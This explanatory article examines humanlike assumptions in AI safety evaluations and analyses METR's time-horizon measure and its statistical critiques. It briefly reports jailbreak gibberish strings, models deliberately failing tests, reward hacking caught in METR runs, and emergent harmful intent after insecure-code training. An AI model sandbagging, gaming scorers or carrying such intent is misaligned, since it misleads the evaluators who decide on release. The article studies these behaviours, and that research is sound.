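# Humanlike assumptions in AI safety methods that claim not to depend on how AI thinks

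## What it means for a safety method to make no assumption about AI minds

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through misuse, accidents, or systems pursuing goals their developers never intended. Most current work concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These are neural networks that learn to predict text from large amounts of human writing, and that developers then train further to act as assistants. Developers don't program a model's abilities line by line, and there is not yet a reliable way to identify them from the billions of numbers inside it, but someone still has to decide whether the model is safe to release.

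Researchers have therefore come to rely on methods that leave the inside alone. Call a safety method mind-agnostic if its users intend its conclusions to hold whatever the AI's internal cognition is like. Here are some plain examples:

- A developer gives a model fifty exercises in breaking into computers and counts how many it solves. This is a capability test.
- A developer pays a group of people to spend two weeks trying to make a model explain how to produce a poison, and keeps a list of what worked. This is a red-team exercise.
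- An AI agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools, deletes a company's customer records. An investigator writes down what happened, files the case under a category of failure and recommends a fix. This is an incident report.

In each case the evidence is something the system did, so nobody has to decide whether it has beliefs, wants anything, or reasons as a person would.

### Why researchers want such methods

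Modern AI systems are opaque. Nobody can prove in advance what the network will do, so evidence about how it behaves has to come from testing. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives this as the reason capability tests have become a central part of safety arguments.

Researchers also disagree about what kind of thing a model is. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of the AI company Anthropic, describe the range of opinion. At one end, the model is an alien creature with its own goals, wearing a friendly assistant as a mask. At the other, it is a neutral simulation engine that has no goals and merely runs a character. They don't know which view is closer to the truth, and a regulator facing a release date can't wait for them to find out. A method that gave the right answer under either view would be very useful.

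Red teaming means searching for inputs or situations in which a system behaves badly. Elicitation means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can in a test, for example by rewording the request, supplying tools or training it further on similar tasks. A human baseline is people's measured performance on a task, which helps readers interpret an AI's result. Under the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), developers who use a human baseline report the number of participants, their qualifications and resources, and how their test differed from the AI's. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has committed to stronger safeguards. Buhl, Sett and colleagues explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that developers set these thresholds in company-wide safety frameworks, where they also describe how they will measure whether a model has crossed one.

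### Where people get into the method

Those definitions don't refer to minds, but a method can still contain a humanlike assumption, which is a premise that holds only if the AI's abilities, behaviour or errors are organised as people's are. There are four places to look for one.

Humanlike assumptions can enter through the choice of inputs. Testers can't try everything, so they try what seems likely to cause trouble, and they judge this largely from experience with people. Marks and colleagues mention that researchers used a computer search to find strings of near-gibberish that make some models comply with harmful requests. Experience with people would not suggest trying such strings. Poor record-keeping makes this gap in testing harder to spot. According to *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026), human red teamers can work from undocumented or arbitrary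 definitions of what they are testing, which outsiders then struggle to verify.

The unit of measurement can also introduce a humanlike assumption. Evaluators often score an AI in human terms, such as an exam grade, a level like "apprentice", or a time horizon, which is how long humans take to complete the tasks that the AI completes with a stated probability. These units help predict what the AI will be able to do next only to the extent that tasks that are harder for people are also harder for the AI.

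Testers mostly measure an AI's ability by describing a task in words and reading the answer. This works well enough with people, because someone who is able and willing to do a task can generally do it on request.

The last place a humanlike assumption can enter is the label given to a failure. An investigator who attributes the deleted records to "carelessness" also assumes a human explanation, which suggests a human remedy such as a checklist. Checklists help careless people, but whether they help an AI agent needs to be tested.

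One way to check a method for humanlike assumptions is to ask whether its conclusion would change if the AI's abilities or errors were arranged quite unlike a person's. In the incident report example, "The agent deleted 40,000 records at 3 a.m." would still be true, but the prediction "A reminder to be careful will prevent the next one" may be false if the agent's errors are unlike a person's.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) expresses this check mathematically for exams. It represents a person's grasp of a concept, such as the haiku, as a function f that marks every possible example as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct function is f*, and F_h is the set of functions that people actually hold, including mistaken ones. People misunderstand haikus in a small number of regular ways. For example, someone who believes the syllable pattern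 is 5-8-5 will get every poem wrong in the same way. An examiner can therefore choose a small set of questions S, called a keystone, such that any function in F_h that agrees with f* on S agrees with it everywhere. This is why a short exam can certify that a person understands the concept.

Let F_l be the set of functions that language models can hold. The exam is a valid test of models if F_l = F_h, though it is enough for every model misunderstanding to be one that some human also has. If models can get haikus wrong in ways no human does, a model may answer all of S correctly and still not have the concept.

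Mancoridis and colleagues looked for such cases in seven models from 2024 and early 2025. The models defined 32 concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they failed about 40% of the tasks that required producing or editing an example, and got somewhat more than a quarter of yes-or-no classifications wrong. Those models are out of date, and the rates are no guide to current ones. The human half of the comparison is also open to doubt, since many students can recite a definition they can't use. But the condition F_l = F_h doesn't depend on these numbers, and anyone who treats an exam score as proof of understanding relies on something like it.

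### "It failed the test, so it lacks the ability"

Safety arguments rely more often on an AI system failing at a task than on it succeeding. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out a full argument from failure for cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting; aviation and nuclear power already use them. This one is based on inability, the claim that the system can't do the harmful thing even without safeguards. Goemans and colleagues chose inability because it is the simplest and best understood argument, and because developers at the time were already largely relying on it, often without saying so explicitly.

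The argument starts from a way in which harm could occur, such as a non-expert using the AI's help to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure as effectively as a "cybersecurity apprentice". Evaluators pick tasks that stand in for this ability, here capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. If the model does no better than the apprentices, the evaluators conclude that it can't supply the help. This reasoning replaces a claim about the world ("it is bad at finding vulnerabilities") with a claim about a test ("it fails the vulnerability tasks"). Goemans and colleagues acknowledge the substitution and state its condition, which is that the tasks and test conditions must be representative of the real-world scenario.

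Among other things, that condition requires that the tasks represent the ability being tested. In people, skill at puzzles and skill at real intrusion come from the same training and tend to rise together. Goemans and colleagues suggest supporting the choice of tasks with expert judgement or baseline experiments, but both draw mainly on how the skills are related in humans. A model could have one skill without the other, in which case the conclusion would not hold.

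The template also relies on a human ordering of difficulty. It directs evaluators to the "easiest" routes to harm, those that need the least sophisticated abilities, on the reasoning that a system that can't manage these is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. But Marks and colleagues describe models with advanced mathematical abilities that said 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and others that couldn't count the r's in "strawberry". An evaluator who used those tasks as the easiest tests would have wrongly concluded that the models couldn't do harder ones. If AI abilities don't follow the human ordering, failure on the easy routes is little evidence about the hard ones.

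The model could have failed on purpose, as people sometimes do. The premise that it was trying is open to doubt on any view of what the model is, so the premise is weak but not humanlike.

The remaining premise is that the test gave the ability a fair chance to appear. Philosophers have already drawn many of the relevant distinctions.

### Failing for the wrong reasons

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) start from an old distinction in cognitive science between competence and performance. Competence is a system's capacity to meet some standard under fair conditions, while performance is how close its behaviour comes to that standard on a given occasion. For example, a student may do well on an exam by cheating despite lacking competence, or do badly because they panicked despite being well prepared.

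Millière and Rathkopf distinguish two errors. Anthropomorphic bias is crediting an AI with human qualities without justification. Anthropocentric bias is denying an AI an ability because it does not show or exercise that ability as humans do. They observe that psychologists who study people infer competence from good performance and a lack of competence from bad performance, while researchers who study language models tend to make only the second inference. They suspect that the field has overcorrected for anthropomorphic bias and drifted into anthropocentric bias.

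A model can fail for at least three reasons that have nothing to do with lacking the ability.

A test may require more than the ability it is meant to measure. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested models' knowledge of grammar in two ways. They asked models which of two sentences was better English ("Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied"), and they compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gave better results. Both methods required the models to know grammar, but the question also required them to state a judgement. Models can also seem less able than they are when they are tested under different conditions from people. In one study, people did better than models on deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples into the prompt,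 the models did as well as people or better.

The model may also have had too little computation available. Millière and Rathkopf ran an experimental model that can take more or fewer internal steps before it answers. They asked it to fill the blank in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars and had to buy larger jars because the ____ were too big. The model favoured "jars" after a few steps but switched to "glow sticks" after more, though the question and the model's underlying ability had not changed.

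One mechanism inside a network may interfere with another. In small networks that learn modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces), researchers have found that memorised answers still worsened the results after the networks had learned a general method that worked.

Other cases are less clear. When models did badly on letter puzzles with a scrambled alphabet, Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lack general skill at analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which the models couldn't do reliably without tools. A determined defender could find an excuse like this for any failure. Millière and Rathkopf propose treating each excuse as a hypothesis and testing it by removing the suspected obstacle to see whether performance recovers.

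Millière and Rathkopf are concerned with fairness in the study of cognition. Underrating a model leads to a wrong conclusion in psychology, but in safety testing it may also lead an evaluator to clear the model for release. Millière and Rathkopf recommend looking at the mechanisms inside a model when its behaviour alone can't settle why it failed. However, an evaluator who follows that advice no longer has a purely mind-agnostic test.

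### Human comparisons that assume nothing

A safety method can still compare AI with people without assuming that AI works like them. A human reference point is a comparison made because people are what matters or what readers understand. The apprentice in the cyber argument can serve as one. If the danger is that untrained attackers start to perform at apprentice level, then apprentice level is the right threshold, however the model works internally. Studies of uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI's help than without it, don't need the assumption either, because they measure people's performance.

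That an AI system matched the apprentices on these forty puzzles is a measurement, but concluding that it can do what apprentices can do assumes everything else that comes with being an apprentice. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) explains why this inference is unsafe for exams and personality inventories. Test designers fit the questions, scoring and interpretation to a defined human population, and outside that population the scores may not mean what they usually mean. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish observable performance from claims about underlying capacities.

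People don't notice that they generalize from what they have seen a model do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples of people who saw a model get something right or wrong and then guessed where else it would succeed. The guesses followed regular patterns, but these matched the models' performance so poorly that, when mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse on the questions people chose to trust it with. The study used models from 2024, but newer models do not by themselves change how people guess.

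### How common the assumptions are in research

In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2026) tried to measure how much human framing there is in the field's papers, using more than 200,000 abstracts. For each sentence that mentions a model, system or network, they hid the noun and used a small language model to estimate how likely "he" or "she" would be in its place, compared with "it". The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so a score above zero means that a human pronoun is more likely. An abstract counts as anthropomorphic if at least one of its sentences does.

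By this measure, the share of anthropomorphic abstracts in computational linguistics rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022. The share rose again across computer science in 2023 and 2024, and was higher for papers on language models. The exact level is unclear, because the text gives 34% to 40% for all papers but the chart of the same data stops at 30%. A more basic limit, which Ibrahim and Cheng acknowledge, is that the measure counts only wording. A researcher can write that a model "struggles" without any result depending on that word. The measure would also miss any humanlike assumption behind a table of exam scores, since the table contains no human pronouns.

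The more useful half of their paper is therefore a list of five assumptions, which they identified by argument rather than by counting.

| Stage | Assumption | An alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Humanlike approaches work best for models | Let models read raw bytes in place of word fragments, or reason without writing out steps |
| Alignment | A safe model must reason about human values and apply them | Write detailed rules for each role, or borrow from control engineering |
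| Evaluation | Humanlike tests are the way to measure a model's abilities | Design tests around how models learn and where that trips them up |
| Understanding behaviour | Humanlike behaviour calls for humanlike judgements and intentions | Treat the output as role-play or simulation |
| Use | Talking to a model is like talking to a person | Offer structured inputs that show what the system can do |

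Mind-agnostic methods rely mostly on the assumptions about evaluation and about understanding behaviour. For evaluation, Ibrahim and Cheng cite Thomas McCoy and colleagues, who ask what problem training made the system solve. A language model learns to predict likely text, so it may make mistakes when the right answer is an unlikely string of words, even on a task that people find simple. McCoy and colleagues found such failures, including in OpenAI's early reasoning model o1. Testers can use this reasoning to choose inputs without relying on human intuition. For behaviour, Ibrahim and Cheng's example is sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. That name may lead researchers to try to correct the behaviour with prompts about independence and self-assertion, as if the model lacked the courage to disagree.

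Ibrahim and Cheng argue for using approaches based on human analogies alongside approaches that aren't. They credit human analogies with advances such as having models reason step by step.

### Whether human analogies help

Eric Drexler takes a harder position in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025). He thinks AI safety treats humanlike agency almost as dogma, taking for granted that any sufficiently capable system will resemble an animal with a life to protect. Evolution kept organisms that survived, he argues, so all of an animal's abilities developed to help it stay alive. Training keeps whatever network settings reduce error on a task, and the objective doesn't include the system's own survival. By default, this produces a system that applies intelligence when someone gives it a job. Arguments that an AI will seek power or resist shutdown assume that it acts on long-term goals,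 and Drexler complains that many writers leave out this condition. He does allow for exceptions, including a large one he calls the mimicry channel, in which language models learn from text by and about people who want to go on living and can reproduce that pattern when the context calls for it.

Marks and colleagues think that channel explains most of an AI assistant's behavior. A model first learns to simulate the kinds of characters in its training text, and further training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view it makes sense to ask what sort of person would give a certain answer, because training a model on that answer makes the Assistant more like that person. The best evidence comes from models that researchers trained to slip security holes into code, which went on to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. The effect went away when the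 researchers changed the training prompts so that the user asked for insecure code. The code was essentially the same in both cases, but writing it shows bad character only if the user didn't ask for it.

*Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* argues more cautiously that agents built on language models share several of the properties that make people dangerous, such as goal-directedness and deceptiveness, but lack the social instincts that keep most people fairly harmless. Rejecting the comparison to humans carries its own risk, because people tend to replace it with another comparison. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* describes the opposite mistake of imagining an AI as cold and logical because machines are, and notes that one person can make both mistakes at once.

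The limits of the persona account are unsettled. Marks and colleagues recommend thinking in human terms about the character but not about the network that produces it. They expect that much heavier post-training could weaken the account, though they saw no sign of this during 2025. Later in 2026, the pseudonymous commentator Roon was less sure of the account in remarks reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Anthropomorphizing AI?* (2026). Roon still thinks that refusing all human analogies is now the greater danger, but finds that extensive reinforcement learning (training by reward) pulls models away from human psychology. According to Roon, misaligned models become obsessed with whatever is scoring them, and a normally helpful model can turn bad in particular domains.

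Most of this disagreement is about whether a model wants things, and whether it wants them as people do. The methods described here depend far more on a model's abilities and errors, about which the two camps disagree less than they seem to. Marks and colleagues expect the Assistant to have humanlike intentions, but they also say that the limits of the underlying network can make its execution bizarre, as with the miscounted letters. So a reader can accept the whole persona account and still have no reason to think that a model finds the same things hard as people do, or that its skills occur together as theirs do. Millière and Rathkopf would use human abilities as a starting point for the search, open to revision as results come in. Used that way, a bad analogy wastes a few experiments. If the same analogy is an unexamined premise in an argument that a model is safe to release, the mistake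 might not come to light until the model does something that the argument had ruled out.

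## Human working time as a measure of task difficulty: METR's time horizon

METR, a research non-profit, publishes time horizons, which express AI ability in human working time. By this measure, the leading model of 2019 could do tasks that take people about two seconds, and the leading models of late 2026 can do tasks that take people about a working week. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, METR's chart of these figures helped prompt calls to slow AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

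METR counts a model's successes and failures on tasks and takes no position on how the model arrives at them. But it measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes people, which assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for a model.

### How METR computes a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six of them are single steps that take a developer at most 30 seconds. The others run from one minute to 30 hours, and include seven machine-learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each. Every task has written instructions and a program that scores the result. These five give an idea of the range:

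| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script (a file of commands) from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster |

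METR then hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience and timed them on the tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to work as quickly as possible. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work.

When several people completed a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which a single very slow worker affects less than the ordinary average. If one person took 30 minutes and another took 120, the geometric mean is the square root of 30 × 120, or 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 75.

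Next the AI attempts the same tasks. METR connects the model to a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and runs it in a loop. Kwa and colleagues ran each AI about eight times on every task; METR now runs each one six times. Staff check for reward hacking, where a model gets past the scoring program without doing the task, and re-score any runs where they find it.

Each run counts as a success or a failure. When a task produces a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at a human level. On the eight-hour research problems, for instance, an AI passes if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

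The last step is to fit a curve for each AI. The curve gives the probability p that the AI succeeds at a task with human time t:

p = σ((log h − log t) · β)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The formula is easier to read as odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

The fit finds the values of h and β that best match the AI's record. When t equals h, the odds are 1, so h is the human working time at which the AI has an even chance of success, called its 50% time horizon. The value of β describes how quickly the AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

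An AI with h = 120 minutes and, for illustration, β = 0.7 has odds of 2^0.7, or about 1.6, of completing a one-hour task, which is a 62% chance. On a four-hour task its chance is 38%. Its 80% horizon is the task length t at which the odds are 4, so 120/t must equal 4^(1/0.7), or about 7.2, which makes t about 17 minutes. An AI with a two-hour horizon may thus be dependable only on tasks that take people about a quarter of an hour. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1.

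By the same arithmetic, this AI would succeed one time in five on tasks of about 14.5 hours. That end of the curve may matter more for safety, since an attacker who can keep retrying needs only one success. However, the 20% and 80% horizons are not separate measurements, because both are calculated from the curve's two fitted numbers, h and β.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works on them. When the AI succeeds, it is usually several times faster than a person, partly because it often writes code in one go and has less to look up.

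Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates, and the points fell close to a straight line. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 and 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. It doubled about every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

### Whose time METR measures

METR times people who know their field but are new to the particular task. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelance contractor two hours. Someone who already knows the project may need far less time. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a small set of jobs that METR staff had done on METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. At that ratio, a job that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer about 7 to 24 minutes.

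Timing newcomers is still defensible. On those jobs, the AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted and worse than the maintainers' times did. A model also hasn't seen the code before, so a newcomer is the closer comparison. But many people who read "two hours" will think of two hours of their own work on a project they know well.

METR also leaves out failed attempts when it estimates how long a task takes. On the longer tasks, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, so nearly half were left out. Suppose four people try a task, one finishes in two hours, and the other three give up after five. METR would rate it as a two-hour task, though most of them would have needed more than five. Thomas Kwa defends the choice in a January 2026 note for METR, saying that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. He agrees that counting each failure as evidence of a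 longer task would increase the estimates.

Many of the longest tasks have no measured human completion time. In Time Horizon 1.1, a revision from January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. People had completed timed baselines for only 5 of those 31, so METR uses estimates for the other 26. These estimates may be quite good, but they are people's opinions of how long people would take, and they cover the part of the scale that matters most for the newest models.

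Kwa writes that METR mostly builds tasks that models can't yet do but might manage within a year or two, which could bias the selection of tasks even if each one is fair. Scoring by program excludes work that a program can't score. It also makes the suite more like the exercises developers use in training, because developers can train models on anything a program can score.

### How errors in the human times affect the result

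Some of these errors don't affect the trend. The formula uses only the ratio h/t, so if every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too. On a logarithmic chart, all the points move up by the same distance and the slope doesn't change.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, worked this through on METR's data. METR treats each task's human time as an exact number. ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, treated it as uncertain, allowing for failed attempts, for tasks that only a few people tried, and for tasks with no human success. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Individual horizons moved much more:

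- Including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%.
- Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.
- A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

So "this model has a two-hour horizon" is a much less reliable claim than "horizons have been doubling every few months". Kwa makes the same distinction in his note. METR had estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa says that METR is serious about those error bars, and that he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5. He sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one, but he stands by the slope of the trend.

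An error that affects all tasks equally doesn't change the slope, but an error that grows with the length of the task can. Kwa replies that the tasks' lengths cover a range of about 10,000 to 1, so such an error would matter little. A rough calculation supports this for the long-run trend. If the times for the longest tasks were three times too long, the times for the shortest were right, and the error grew evenly in between, a measured doubling time of seven months should really be about eight.

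He is less confident about the recent trend. His colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out that most of the long tasks have no timed baselines, so a systematic mistake there could mislead METR about how much progress sped up in 2025. The same threefold error distorts the trend much more if all of it falls between one hour and 30 hours. A measured doubling time of four months should then be nearly six. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may also have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, another error of this type that the data could not rule out. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the true growth in horizons would be faster than the chart shows.

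By early 2026 METR also had a more basic problem because it was running out of tasks the models couldn't do. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, describes this in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January she had predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She now thought her forecast was much too low, but the measurement could barely distinguish a five-hour model from a sixty-hour one. In May, METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

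High reliability is hard to measure for a different reason. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of human time, with almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero. This chart therefore can't provide the evidence for a safety argument that depends on what an AI does almost every time.

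### Does more human time mean more difficulty for AI?

All of that concerns whether METR has measured human time correctly. Even if its measurements were perfect, human time might not be a good guide to how hard a task is for AI.

On METR's tasks, human working time is on average a good guide to how hard a task is for models. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for roughly 80% of the variation in models' average success. This isn't surprising, since longer tasks usually have more steps and so more places to go wrong.

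Human time predicts an AI's success less well on individual tasks. If it alone determined difficulty, an AI with a two-hour horizon would have an even chance on each two-hour task. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AIs. If success depended only on human time and chance, an AI's repeated runs at a task should all have ended the same way in about 60% of cases, but they did so in 83%. Something about those tasks that human time doesn't capture makes them easy or hard for a given AI.

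METR's change of tasks in January also suggests that human time doesn't determine how difficult a task is for AI. With the new suite, the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Chance explains some of this, and METR had also revised some of the human times. But METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. If human time determined difficulty for AI, the choice of tasks of a given length would matter much less.

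Testing the premise properly requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from people. Item-response theory, a family of statistical methods long used for school and psychological tests, provides one. It estimates the test-takers' abilities and the questions' difficulties together, using only the record of who passed which questions. A question is hard if even strong test-takers miss it, and a test-taker is strong if they pass hard questions. Each definition depends on the other, but with enough test-takers and questions a computer can find the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once.

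In the simplest version, called the Rasch model, AI number j has an ability α_j and task number i has a difficulty θ_i. Then

log odds of success = α_j − β θ_i

METR's formula has almost exactly this form. The log-odds are β log h − β log t, where log t, the logarithm of human time, replaces the difficulty θ. The humanlike assumption lies entirely in this substitution. Kwa and colleagues note that an item-response analysis estimates each task's difficulty from the test-takers' results, whereas METR bases it on how long the task takes humans.

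Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, took METR's 228 tasks and the results of 26 AIs and undid the substitution. Each task in their main model has its own AI difficulty, which the model learns from the AIs' successes and failures. They then describe how that difficulty relates to human time:

θ_i = f(log₂ t_i) + family effect + individual effect

The function f converts human time into the average AI difficulty of tasks of that length. The family effect allows for groups of similar tasks that are all easier or harder than average for their length, and the individual effect does the same for single tasks. METR's method amounts to assuming that f is a straight line, so that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian let f bend but not turn downwards, so their analysis could not have found a range where longer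 tasks are easier for AI on average.

Over most of the range, f was close to a straight line, which is good evidence for METR's premise on these tasks. But f is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is, on average, hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes 3 minutes.

On METR's chart, going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is the same size of step as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both are a factor of ten. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the first step is much easier, because an AI that is good enough for 3-minute tasks is already almost good enough for 30-minute ones, so a small gain in ability raises its horizon from 3 minutes to 30. They compared an AI with a 4-minute horizon to one with a 15-minute horizon and found that the two had similar chances of success at tasks of every length.

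A more flexible curve always fits the data it was fitted to at least as well, so Nguyen and Fithian tested theirs on tasks left out of the fitting. They divided the 79 families of tasks into five groups, fitted the models to four groups, predicted the results on the fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted every group. For comparison, they used a version of METR's fit in which all AIs share one β, because it predicted better than METR's original. Both their main model and a simpler one with the same kind of bending curve predicted better than this version on all 12 measures they used.

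Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mainly models of the GPT-4 era. The difference was too small to be sure of for nearly every individual AI, so the evidence comes from pooling them. The old and new curves almost coincide for the strongest models, so the correction does little to the horizons of recent systems. It matters because it shows that the relationship between human time and difficulty for AIs can change from one part of the scale to another.

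### An ability score without the minutes

Nguyen and Fithian also left out the conversion to human time and plotted the ability score α that their model gives every AI. The score has no natural unit, so they stretched and shifted its scale to match METR's published horizons as closely as possible. The two sets of numbers were then almost identical (R² = 0.996). METR's horizons were visibly closer to this rescaled score than to the corrected horizons that Nguyen and Fithian had calculated from the same model.

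The score still depends partly on human time, which helps the model estimate how difficult each task is. But one can estimate the difficulties and abilities from the AI results alone and bring in human time afterwards. Nguyen and Fithian found that this version predicted almost as well.

The results match because METR's straight-line fit uses an AI's results on every task, from seconds to many hours, and the flat stretch is only a small part of that range. Over the whole suite, the straight line is close enough to rank the models correctly and space them sensibly. It misleads only when someone reads the result as a number of minutes in the region where task length is a poor guide to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR may have been estimating an AI ability score all along. If f does bend, they say, the result should not be called a time horizon, though it may still be a valuable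 measurement.

So METR's chart depends less on the humanlike assumption than the formula suggests. The order of the models and the relative size of most steps between them come from which tasks the models pass. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. But saying that AI can now do "a week of work", or that the amount doubles every few months, requires converting ability into human time.

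For tasks the model has already attempted, the human times are only a reference point. But a prediction about a new batch of two-hour tasks depends on whether human time also tracks how hard those tasks are for the model.

Long-range forecasts depend on the same being true of tasks longer than any in the suite. Suppose a developer has set a capability threshold at a horizon of 100 hours, and its current model has a horizon of ten. With a doubling time of four months, the developer seems to have about 13 months to prepare. But if f has another flat stretch between 10 and 100 hours, one modest improvement could take the next model past the threshold. If f is unusually steep there, reaching the threshold could take years. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect new, longer tasks to continue the straight line, and a method that assumes a straight line can't detect departures from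 it.

Their analysis is also limited by its assumptions that the tasks represent real work, that a single number can describe a task's difficulty for all AIs, and that METR's human times are meaningful and well measured. The last assumption is doubtful for the longest tasks, because most tasks of eight hours or more have only estimated times. That part of f therefore mostly shows how AI difficulty relates to estimates of human time.

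Reporting the ability score instead of the time horizon would avoid the problem of conversion, but most readers would not know what an ability of 1.8 means. The horizon is easier for a reader such as a government minister to understand, because they can picture a week of a programmer's work.

### Longer tasks, and tasks that need judgment

On 20 November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tested public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. The new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old one (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). METR's time horizon chart still measures difficulty in human working time.

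Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and projected a one-month horizon, which they count as 167 working hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the present rate continues, the horizon will grow from 40 hours to 167 in a little over seven months.

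The meaning of a one-month horizon is less clear. In his January note, Kwa warned that most jobs that take people months involve working with others, while all of METR's tasks at that time were self-contained. He asked whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could replace someone on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole project alone. He thought the question had no right answer because METR then had no tasks that involved going back and forth with a person.

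METR also gave the models tasks that call for judgment, and they did worse on these. In one, the models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move to more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

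A likely reason is how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. Whether a program can check the answer doesn't necessarily depend on how long the task takes a person. Models that can finish a week's worth of programming are still worse than people at reading and scoring a philosophical argument, which takes a person less than a week. There is a similar gap in visual computer work, where Kwa estimated time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

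## Office tasks on which human time hardly predicts AI success

Nearly all of METR's tasks come from software and neighbouring technical fields. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT's FutureTech group, looked at ordinary paid work and found that AI fails only slightly more often at tasks that take people longer. When a task takes people ten times as long, an AI's predicted chance of success falls from 60% to about 53%.

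### How the study worked

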